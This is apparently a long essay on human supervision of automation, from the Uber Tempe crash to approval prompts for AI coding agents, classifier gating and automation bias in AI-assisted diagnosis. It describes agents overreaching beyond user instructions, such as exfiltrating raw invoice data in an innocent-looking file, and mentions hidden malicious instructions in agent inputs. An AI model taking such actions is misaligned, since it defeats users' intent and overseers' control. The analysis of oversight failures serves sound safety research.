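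Waymo also asks drivers to rate their own fatigue in regular surveys and does not use the answers to judge their performance. Tired drivers can take a break, exercise or do different work for the day, so they have little reason to hide their fatigue. If the cabin camera detects fatigue, the car can sound a tone, vibrate the seat and flash a light, and a person elsewhere can watch live video of the driver. Francesca Favaro, who leads Waymo's safety research and best practices, told Axios that cameras can help but technology alone is not the solution (*Smart cars' biggest safety risk?*, 2022).

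Waymo says more than ten years of road testing convinced it that prevention and monitoring were not enough without such active measures. This experience is relevant, but Waymo used all of these methods together, so we can't tell from its record how much the side tasks contribute.

### Breaks and rotation

Breaks can restore detection, as Mackworth found, but much of the decline comes within minutes, so a break every few hours comes too late to prevent it. Working rules differ enormously in how long they let people continue. The figures for Uber's test drivers below come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

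| Job | Longest spell without a break | Break |
|---|---|---|
| Baggage X-ray screeners in the EU | 20 minutes | 10 minutes away from the images |
| Air traffic controllers in the UK | 2 hours | 30 minutes |
| Uber test drivers until March 2018 | 4.5 hours | 20 to 40 minutes |
| Uber test drivers from December 2018 | 2 hours | Compulsory |

Screeners can spend their 10 minutes off searching bags or directing passengers, so the rule requires few extra staff. Where there is no other work, giving people 10 minutes off after every 20 on means employing three people for every two posts.

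The evidence for the 20-minute limit is mixed. In a 2016 study, Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez analysed four months of airport screeners' scores on planted threats. When bags came quickly, screeners caught fewer threats in longer spells, and the decline began within the first 10 minutes. But in a 2020 study by Buser and two colleagues, professional screeners examined simulated bags for an hour, and detection did not clearly decline. People may try harder in an experiment than at work. The limit is a sensible precaution, but it could be too long for a busy checkpoint and needlessly short for a quiet one.

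Rotation suits baggage screening because each bag can be judged on its own. Someone who takes over a moving car or a sector of airspace must first work out what is happening, so frequent handovers would create more moments when nobody fully understands the situation.

No break rule would have prevented the best-known failure by a paid supervisor, because she had been driving for only about 45 minutes and investigators found no evidence that she was tired.

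### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo XC90, had an experimental system that did all the driving on a fixed route while an operator behind the wheel watched for mistakes. Uber trained its operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. The operator in this car had completed the route 73 times.

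Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide, lit road, away from any crosswalk. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. But its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The system classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and ignored her earlier positions each time the classification changed, so it never correctly predicted her path.

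With 1.2 seconds left, the system calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second at that point, in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent a crash. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other, so only the operator could still have prevented the crash.

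She had been looking down for about five seconds when she looked up, about one second before impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash.

Video from the cabin shows that she had been looking away throughout the trip. She spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads, nearly 11 minutes, looking towards the bottom of the centre console. She did so 23 times in the last three minutes. On her first lap of the route, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same road.

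She was not watching the road on either the NTSB's account or her lawyers'. Streaming service records show that her account was playing a television show for the whole trip, and the NTSB concluded that she was watching her phone. According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another phone on her knee.

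The NTSB called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". It was also deliberate misuse, since she had put a phone in the console before the drive began. The two explanations are compatible, because dozens of uneventful trips could have persuaded her that looking away was safe. When the system signalled that it was disengaging, about 19 minutes before the crash, she took the wheel within three seconds. Ten seconds later she switched the automation back on, and it gave no further warning until 0.2 seconds before impact.

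### One operator instead of two

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, while the other sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, checking the car's path and noting unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person. A new tablet had made the notes quicker to enter, and having one operator per car let the company run more cars. Other companies, including GM's Cruise, kept two people, according to Fortune (2019).

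The NTSB found that the change gave the remaining operator more to do, including looking away from the road to use the tablet. The change also removed a second chance to spot a hazard and a reminder of the operator's responsibilities. In Tempe, the reminder might have mattered more than the second chance to spot Herzberg. A colleague with a laptop could easily have missed her too, but few people would stream a show for 40 minutes beside someone the company encouraged to report phone use.

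Managers did not replace that colleague's scrutiny with their own. The cars had cabin cameras, but supervisors told investigators they rarely reviewed the video, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators through such reviews who had broken the phone ban. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its policy was to dismiss anyone who used a phone while operating a vehicle. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash. She had received a performance award for the last three months of 2017.

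Random checks would have taken little time. A manager who viewed 10 random moments of video from the parts of this trip when the car was moving would have had about a 98 percent chance (1 − 0.66¹⁰) of seeing her look down at least once. One such moment proves little, since an operator may be glancing at the tablet, but three or four would have justified watching more of the video.

The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient supervision of testing, as contributing factors.

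### What Uber changed, and who faced charges

Uber stopped all testing on public roads after the crash and resumed that December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. It went back to two people per car. The driver now only had to watch the road and take over when needed, while the passenger used the tablet and acted as a second observer. A new camera sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay.

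These changes addressed most of what had gone wrong, but Uber made them all at once and also drove its cars much more slowly, so we cannot tell from its later record how much the second person helped. Uber sold its self-driving unit to a competitor, Aurora, in a deal that closed in January 2021.

Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide and declined to charge Uber. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, LAist reports. Her lawyer argued that Uber shared the blame because it had sent her out without a second employee. A prosecutor told the judge that the operator had "one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road.

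The prosecutor described the operator's job correctly, but the NTSB had concluded that people are very poor at it. A conviction may deter other operators from streaming television, but it does nothing to make a company pay for a second operator or review its own video.

### When two people rely on each other

In theory, a second observer is very effective. If each person catches a share *p* of failures, and they miss different ones purely by chance, together they catch

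1 − (1 − *p*)².

Two people who each catch 70 percent would therefore catch 91 percent together. The formula assumes that each tries as hard as they would alone, but people often try less hard when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing. In 1979 the psychologist Bibb Latané and two colleagues asked students to shout as loudly as they could. Students who wrongly believed one other person was shouting with them produced only 82 percent as much sound as when they believed they were alone.

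In 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues compared how individuals and two-person crews supervised automation in a simulated cockpit. The crews were just as likely as individuals to miss events that the automation failed to report and to follow its instructions when other instruments contradicted them.

Second checks can also lose their value because the first person influences the second. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues observed nurses giving medicines at an Australian children's hospital, where two nurses had to check many of the doses. The nurses nearly always did the second check, but only about 1 percent of these checks were independent. In most of the others, one nurse gave the other information that could shape the result, and errors were about as common as with a single check.

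The effects add up. If *m* is the share of failures that each person misses and *r* is the correlation between their misses, both miss a share *m*² + *rm*(1 − *m*):

| Arrangement | Each person catches | At least one catches |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 70% | 70% |
| Two people, full effort, independent misses | 70% | 91% |
| Two people who relax, independent misses | 55% | 80% |
| Two people who relax, correlation of 0.5 | 55% | 67% |

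In the last row, the organisation pays two people and gets a worse result than it would from one. The figures are invented, but they show that both people can relax somewhat as long as they miss different things. If their misses are independent, each person's detection rate could fall from 70 to about 45 percent before the pair did worse than one person working at full effort.

Social loafing decreases when people know that others can identify their individual contribution. Two reviewers should therefore record their answers separately before seeing each other's, and the organisation should score each reviewer. This is harder in a car, where both people face the same road and may be distracted by the same conversation. Uber's later arrangement at least gave the driver sole responsibility for taking over, so neither person could assume the other would brake.

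### The price in convenience

People buy automation to do less, so an active role takes away some of the benefit. In the survey of 1,260 owners, between 66 and 76 percent of each group preferred to let the system handle the driving, and 13 to 18 percent preferred to be involved in the steering. People may feel differently before they own such a car. IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation* reports that drivers in another survey appeared to prefer features that required them to stay engaged.

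Some active roles sacrifice more than others. With cooperative steering, a driver who doesn't want to steer loses nothing. Working manually for ten minutes of a 90-minute session means losing 11 percent of the automation's help. A second operator doubles the labour cost, which is why Uber's decision to use only one was tempting.

The usual reply is that convenience has little value in a safety role, because a supervisor who does nothing adds little safety. The Tempe operator's behaviour partly supports this. She took over within three seconds when the system signalled that it was disengaging, but not when it failed without any useful warning. An idle supervisor can therefore still help when the automation detects its own failure. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* describes an experiment on ways of dividing a control task between a person and a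 computer. In normal conditions, people did best when the computer carried out the actions, but they recovered less well from its failures if they had taken no part in those actions.

Active control can also reduce safety if the person makes far more mistakes than the machine. Suppose a car's automation makes 10 dangerous mistakes per million hours, and an idle driver catches 30 percent of them, which leaves seven. If driving manually for a ninth of the time raised the catch rate to 60 percent, about 3.6 of the automation's mistakes would go uncaught, plus the driver's own mistakes while driving manually. Manual driving would improve safety only if the driver made fewer than about 31 dangerous mistakes per million hours of it, roughly three times the automation's rate. If the automation improved tenfold, the limit would fall to about three per million hours, and many drivers might be safer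 letting the car drive the whole time.

When people refuse an active role, or would do harm in one, a company gains more from safeguards that don't depend on them. After the Tempe crash, Volvo simulated it with the emergency braking that Uber had switched off, assuming that the system's sensors worked perfectly. The simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her path and slowed to less than 10 mph before impact in the other three.

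## Approving the actions of AI agents

Someone working with an AI agent usually supervises it one approval prompt at a time, whereas a driver supervises a car continuously. The agent shows what it is about to do and waits for a yes or a no. This should be easier than driving because nothing happens until the person answers, but the prompts are frequent and nearly all of them are about harmless actions.

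### Forty prompts for one bug

In Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, a user describes a task, such as repairing a program that fails a test. The language model proposes an action, and the software around the model compares it with the user's permission rules. Reading a file normally needs no approval. In manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the software prompts the user before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network. The user can allow the action once, allow all actions of that kind without further prompts, or refuse. The model then gets the result and proposes its next action.

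Repairing a program takes many steps that need approval, because the agent changes something, runs the tests, reads the error and tries again. If each attempt involves two edits, one installation and one test run, ten attempts produce 40 approval prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the number of security decisions at dozens or hundreds a day.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners, one of whom complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". They then surveyed 115 practitioners. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skimmed them and 21 percent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People probably overstate their diligence in such surveys. Of the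 16 users in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used the "Always Allow" button just to make prompts go away. By the summer of 2026, 62 percent of Claude Code users had at some point turned prompts off or told the software to stop asking about shell commands.

### Habituation to security warnings

This decline in care is usually called approval fatigue, as in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), though it can happen to well-rested people too. Psychologists use the term habituation for a weakening response to something that keeps recurring without consequence, and security researchers have studied it for years in people's responses to computer warnings.

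In 2010 Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell showed different versions of a consent dialog to more than 80,000 users of a privacy tool. More people accepted the dialog when it looked like a licence agreement, presumably because they had clicked through many of those before.

In a 2018 paper, Anthony Vance and colleagues studied how the habit develops. They scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes as they viewed security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention fell with repetition and partly recovered between days. In a second experiment, people saw permission warnings as they installed phone apps over three weeks. They heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much smaller for people whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

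Cristian Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested a more forceful remedy in 2014. Participants dismissed the same dialog repeatedly until the text in one field changed. With an ordinary dialog, only about a third of people responded to the change after heavy repetition. Making people wait before they could dismiss the dialog helped, but the share who responded still fell with repetition. When people had to interact with the field, for example by typing out its contents, repetition made no difference.

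An approval prompt could do the same by making the user type a folder's name before the agent deletes it. But participants in that trial used the dialog for minutes rather than months. They also only had to notice that some text was different, while a user who types a folder's name still has to know whether anyone needs the folder.

### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Code would start in "auto mode" by default for most individual and small-team customers. In this mode, a second model, called a classifier, takes over the user's job of reviewing potentially harmful actions. To support the change, the company published a study of how well people do that job.

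A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they knew only as a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

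The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6 percent. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The published figures are enough to work out how the two sets of answers overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers stopped only 5 percent of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both the classifier and a tester would therefore have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

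Anthropic also reports that testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, but Anthropic does not say whether the vendor randomised how many prompts came before the dangerous one. If it didn't, hasty testers may have been more common in the late group, because someone who approves everything within a second gets through more prompts in an hour than someone who reads them. The blocking rate could then fall even if nobody's scrutiny declined. Anthropic also doesn't give the size of the late group. A decline is still believable, because Bravo-Lillo and colleagues found a threefold fall when they deliberately varied the amount of repetition.

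Fatigue during the session can't be the main explanation, however, because about 83 percent of the early testers also approved the dangerous command. They may have brought the habit from their everyday work. They may also have cared less than usual, since the code wasn't theirs and a mistake would have no consequences for them. But people who know someone is evaluating them may take more care than they normally would.

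Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the average could mean that one tester in seven reads every prompt, or that every tester reads one prompt in seven. An employer would choose reviewers more carefully in the first case and improve the prompts in the second.

The comparison with the classifier also needs caution, because Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product. Its announcement does not list the commands, so outsiders can't judge whether they were unusually easy to classify. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic reported that an earlier version of the classifier missed 17 percent of 52 dangerous actions taken from real sessions. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Zimo Ji and colleagues independently tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests and found a much higher miss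 rate, partly because the classifier did not review every kind of action.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. This supports the testers' results, but users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect the tasks they were doing.

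People do much better in other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without software backgrounds supervise an imaginary assistant through 18 everyday actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. People who approved every action themselves blocked 60 percent of the seven, compared with 13.6 percent in Anthropic's study. They had few prompts, all in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were objectionable. The lower figure therefore applies to people clicking through technical prompts that are nearly always harmless, and should not be taken as a limit on human judgement.

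### Refusing a command and refusing a plan

Claude Code can also write a plan and ask the user to approve it before starting work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of individual permission requests, and says the difference may mean that users examine plans more closely.

People may well review plans more carefully than commands, since a plan is written in ordinary language and arrives while the user is still thinking about the task. But plans also need changing more often. A user may reject a safe plan because it leaves out a feature or takes a clumsy approach, and rejection is a natural way to ask for another draft. Rejecting a plan also disrupts little, whereas refusing a command can stall a job halfway through. People who ask for a plan may also be more inclined to check things.

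The 3 percent refusal rate doesn't show poor scrutiny by itself, either. If only 2 percent of commands deserve refusal, a perfect reviewer will refuse 2 percent. Anthropic's study is much stronger evidence of poor scrutiny than its refusal rates, because Anthropic knew which command in the study was dangerous. A fair comparison would plant equally serious faults in plans and in commands, and measure how many of the faults people catch in each.

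A person who approves a plan also can't be sure the agent will follow it. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Shipi Dhanorkar and colleagues studied developers who supervise coding agents and report that these developers treated the plan as a stand-in for what the agent actually did.

### What a prompt leaves out

Attention helps little if the approval prompt doesn't show what is wrong. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and files and links 105 to weaknesses in user review. In 80 cases the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files.

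Sometimes even a clear description of the next action isn't enough for a user to decide whether to approve it. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, but the agent has filled the file with raw invoice data.

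The researchers asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each person saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 57% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of every step | 68% | 13% | 39 seconds |
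| The same facts, arranged to show their combined consequence | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds |

People were better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones with the last kind of prompt than with the first (sensitivity rose from about 1.3 to 1.8), and more willing to refuse (the response criterion fell from about 0.8 to 0.2). Most of the improvement came from giving them more information. Only 20 people used each version, so the advantage of the last one over the plain log could be due to chance. Real users would catch fewer unsafe requests than these volunteers if unsafe requests were rare.

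Better prompts take longer to read. At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts a day would take 55 minutes, about twice as long as with the short descriptions.

### Attention as a limited budget

If each prompt uses up some of a person's attention, asking about everything could be less safe than asking about less. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns this idea into a model. An automated guard gives each action a risk score, lets low-scoring actions through and sends the rest to a person. After *ℓ* reviews, the person's reliability, meaning the chance of stopping a dangerous action, is

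*r*(*ℓ*) = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*)

where *C* is the person's capacity, the number of reviews they can do before attention starts to slip. Someone with a capacity of 25 stops every dangerous action among the first 25 prompts. By the 45th prompt they stop 60 percent, and from the 65th onwards only 20 percent.

Turan applied the model to 125 actions, 83 of which called for approval or blocking, and varied how many the guard sent to the person:

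| Capacity | Safest share to send to the person | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, sending the person fewer actions prevents more harm. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, and one of them, equally likely to be any of the 100, is dangerous. A person with a capacity of 25 who reviews all 100 has about a 56 percent chance of stopping it. If a guard sends only the 25 actions it rates riskiest, the person will catch the dangerous one whenever it is among them, so the guard does as well as full review if it includes that action about 56 percent of the time.

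This result follows from the assumption that people tire in this way, as Turan acknowledges. No one has fitted the formula to real reviewers, and Anthropic's figures suggest that it greatly overestimates how many dangerous commands they stop. Anthropic's testers stopped about 17 percent early in a session, less than the 20 percent the model assumes for an exhausted reviewer. If people start that low, showing them fewer prompts per session can't help much unless it also changes how they treat each prompt.

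Turan also questions whether there is always a right answer. When three versions of a language model played a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer, the cautious one labelled 45 of the 125 actions safe and the pragmatic one 87. Human reviewers might agree more, but even fully attentive ones will still sometimes disagree about how much risk to accept.

### Busy without checking

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its work without checking it properly. Many described rationing their effort sensibly, checking important work more closely and checking less when they were short of time or the system had done well before.

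Some interviewees had stayed busy without evaluating anything. One described approving steps and asking for fixes while caring only about the final result. Interviewees also differed in whether they noticed they were doing this. One called it a problem of discipline rather than awareness, while another said they might not notice it on a busy day. The first case corresponds to misuse among drivers, and the second to drift.

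One interviewee said that discovering an invented reference had "snapped me out of it". The researchers tested whether this renewed attention lasts in an experiment with 36 programmers, whose coding agent sometimes produced hidden defects. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when one correct piece of work came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is very uncertain. But if attention fades that quickly, catching one planted test would not keep someone alert for the rest of the day.

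### Remedies that start with the person

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents wears away the skills that supervision requires. They want developers to treat the supervisor's needs as seriously as the agent's abilities, and propose six groups of remedies:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | The user records a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation |
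| Choosing what needs approval | The agent finishes a unit of work and presents the changes together |
| Monitoring the supervisor | Software tracks falling review times, or plants known errors |
| Training | People regularly do the task without AI |
| Workload | Breaks, rotation and shared shifts |
| Roles | The approver does not benefit from a quick approval |

The authors acknowledge that people may dislike systems that make them think harder, and that monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance that employers could misuse. One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The authors reply that a search engine only returns results, while an agent acts. They also argue that better explanations won't solve the problem, because using an explanation takes the same critical thinking that heavy reliance on AI weakens. They reject the view that better-behaved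 AI will make supervision unnecessary, because nobody has yet demonstrated such reliability.

The paper makes a good case for combining remedies, but it does not test them on people supervising agents. Some of the remedies would also be hard to apply. For example, a programmer working alone can't separate the roles, because the person who wants the job finished also approves each step.

### Who should approve what

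One position is that a person should pay real attention to every consequential action. Only the user knows what they meant, and they usually have to live with the result. The warning trials also show that a well-designed dialog can limit habituation, at least for a while. In an organisation where one wrong command could shut down a hospital, an hour a day of careful reading may be worthwhile. But people using Hossain and colleagues' best prompt still approved 24 percent of unsafe requests, even though half of all requests were unsafe. Enforcing attention also gives people a reason to avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already start with prompts turned off, so stricter prompts would work only where an employer could stop people from turning them off.

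A second position is that people should approve only plans and irreversible steps. In Salerno and colleagues' study, 77 percent of respondents said they already check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. The agent can do the rest in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do little damage. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84 percent.

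Deciding which steps matter is difficult. Sending report.csv looked routine, so a rule based on single actions might never have flagged it for review. Users don't reliably identify the steps that matter either. Another group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance for four kinds of action. They chose "ask me" for 81 percent of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found large gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

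Showing people fewer prompts may not make them pay closer attention, either. In a third group, a model approved the routine actions, so users saw about 10 prompts instead of 18, including all seven overreaching actions. These users blocked 54 percent of the overreaching actions, no better than the 60 percent among people who reviewed everything. A session of 18 actions may be too short for fatigue to matter, but the result doesn't support the idea that people review each prompt more carefully when they see fewer of them.

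The third position is that automated checks should handle routine approvals, because boredom doesn't affect them. If one action in 5,000 is harmful, a check that misses 11 percent of harmful actions lets one through in about 45,000 actions, while people who miss 86 percent let one through in about 5,800. An organisation could therefore run nearly eight times as many actions with the check before it suffered more harm than with human approval. This assumes that Anthropic's figures hold outside its study, and some of the benefit will be lost if people respond by letting agents run for longer.

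The programmer Simon Willison accepts most of this argument in Willison (2026), *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. He agrees that constant approvals don't make people safe, but points out that the check would still have allowed 11 percent of the dangerous commands. He worries more about malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads than about accidents. An evaluation commissioned by Anthropic found no successful attacks of this kind in 720 attempts against three of Anthropic's models in auto mode. But these were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each, which is weaker evidence than 720 different attacks would be. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and prefers to limit what data and tools an agent can reach, so that a dangerous command that the check misses can do less damage.

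These positions overlap in practice. Auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The main disagreement is over whether people who see only those few prompts will read them properly. A trial could randomly assign programmers to receive either five or 100 prompts a day, then give each person one harmless planted test after a month. With about 130 people in each group, the trial would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 14 to 28 percent in the share of people who catch the test.

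## Reviewing text, code and medical images produced with AI

A person answering an approval prompt decides whether an agent may take an action, whereas a reviewer decides whether to use a finished product, such as a diagnosis, a legal brief or a change to a program. Reviewing is easier than watching a process in one important way, because any error remains in the product. A reviewer whose mind wanders can go back and reread a paragraph, but a driver has only a few seconds to notice a stopped car.

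Reviewers also set their own pace, which helps careful people but lets busy ones skim. A finished text may show no sign of error, unlike a car drifting out of its lane, because a language model can cite an invented court case as fluently as a real one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes it as plausible that such confident wording makes people more likely to accept errors, though none of the studies it covers tested this directly. Reviewers are therefore less at risk than drivers from the vigilance decrement, but more at risk from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer over their own judgement.

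### Doctors who follow wrong advice

Much of the research on this bias comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with what the radiologists believed was new AI software. Its suggestions were right for the first 10 images, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 percent among the least experienced readers and from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced.

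The software in that study was a simulation. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, used real answers from the language model GPT-4. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each from scans and a short description. Some worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three formats:

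| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4 was wrong | Radiologists who gave the same wrong diagnosis | Accuracy compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis | 25% | 25–31% | +5.0 points (not significant) |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 35% (first choice) | 63–80% | +2.5 points (not significant) |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 20% | 30% | +12.2 points |

The ranked list misled doctors most, which is surprising because they use such lists to remind themselves of alternatives. In three of the seven cases where GPT-4's first choice was wrong, the right answer was further down the list. But the comparison between formats isn't quite fair, because GPT-4 got different cases wrong in each, and those it got wrong in the list format may have been harder. The third column also includes radiologists who would have made the same mistake alone. When the researchers looked only at cases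 where GPT-4 was consistently right or consistently wrong, the step-by-step reasoning had no significant benefit.

A stricter measure counts only the people who were right without AI and wrong with it. Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, had eight French pathologists examine 115 larynx biopsies twice, once with AI and once without. The software missed 6 of the 39 cancers. In the 48 assisted readings of those six biopsies, the pathologists missed the cancer 19 times (40 percent), including five times when they had found it without AI. The software had labelled all six answers as low-confidence, but the less experienced pathologists disregarded this. Overall, the AI still cut the share of cancers that the pathologists missed from 17 to 11 percent.

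Five readings out of 48 is about 10 percent. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a similar rate for software that made far fewer mistakes. It was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and the researchers classed 12 of those as harm from adopting its error. If *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, and *a* is the share of wrong outputs that mislead the reviewer, then

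share of reviews harmed = *e* × *a*

which for the lung software is 2.3% × 10%, or about 0.2 percent. A more accurate model can therefore make reviewing safer even if reviewers are no more careful, unless they respond to its accuracy by checking less.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in 20 images, then did so again with AI two weeks later. Wrong advice overturned a correct estimate in about 7 percent of cases. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. More experienced participants relied less on the AI.

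*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) also found that experience mattered. Nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without software that marks possible aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. Half of the scans had at least one false mark. The three least experienced readers rated 63 percent of the falsely marked spots as certainly clear when they worked alone, but only 23 percent when they saw the marks. The three most experienced rated 63 percent as certainly clear both times. The software also helped the least experienced readers find every real aneurysm, up from 69 percent alone.

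Two of the radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up a marked spot even if they doubted it, because they feared legal consequences. So people who follow wrong advice may have examined it carefully and decided that disagreeing was too risky.

Training does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's answers. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the six answers, and this group scored 14 percentage points lower than the other half (95 percent confidence interval 8 to 20). If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points.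 The trial had no untrained doctors, so the training may still have helped.

### Checking emissions figures

The largest of these experiments took place outside medicine. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, recruited 2,784 people online to check carbon dioxide emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each person checked ten figures, and the first three were all wrong for some people and all right for others. Some people had to supply the correct figure whenever they flagged an error.

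That extra requirement made people more likely to accept wrong figures. It added work only when they disagreed with the AI, so agreeing was easier. The radiologists who feared legal consequences faced a similar imbalance. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect, which counts somewhat against the theory that people are inattentive because they lack incentive, though a larger bonus might have worked. People's attitudes to AI predicted their performance best, and sceptics caught more errors.

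Hiring decisions are harder to check because they often have no correct answer. *BiasLab* (2026) describes a study in which people received recommendations from a racially biased AI and chose the candidates it favoured up to 90 percent of the time. Without AI, people chose candidates from different groups at equal rates.

### Answering before the AI does

If people accept an AI's answer because it arrives before they have thought, a designer can make them think first. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and two colleagues applied it to AI advice. Some participants had to answer before seeing the AI's answer, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These measures reduced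 acceptance of wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants disliked the most effective versions most.

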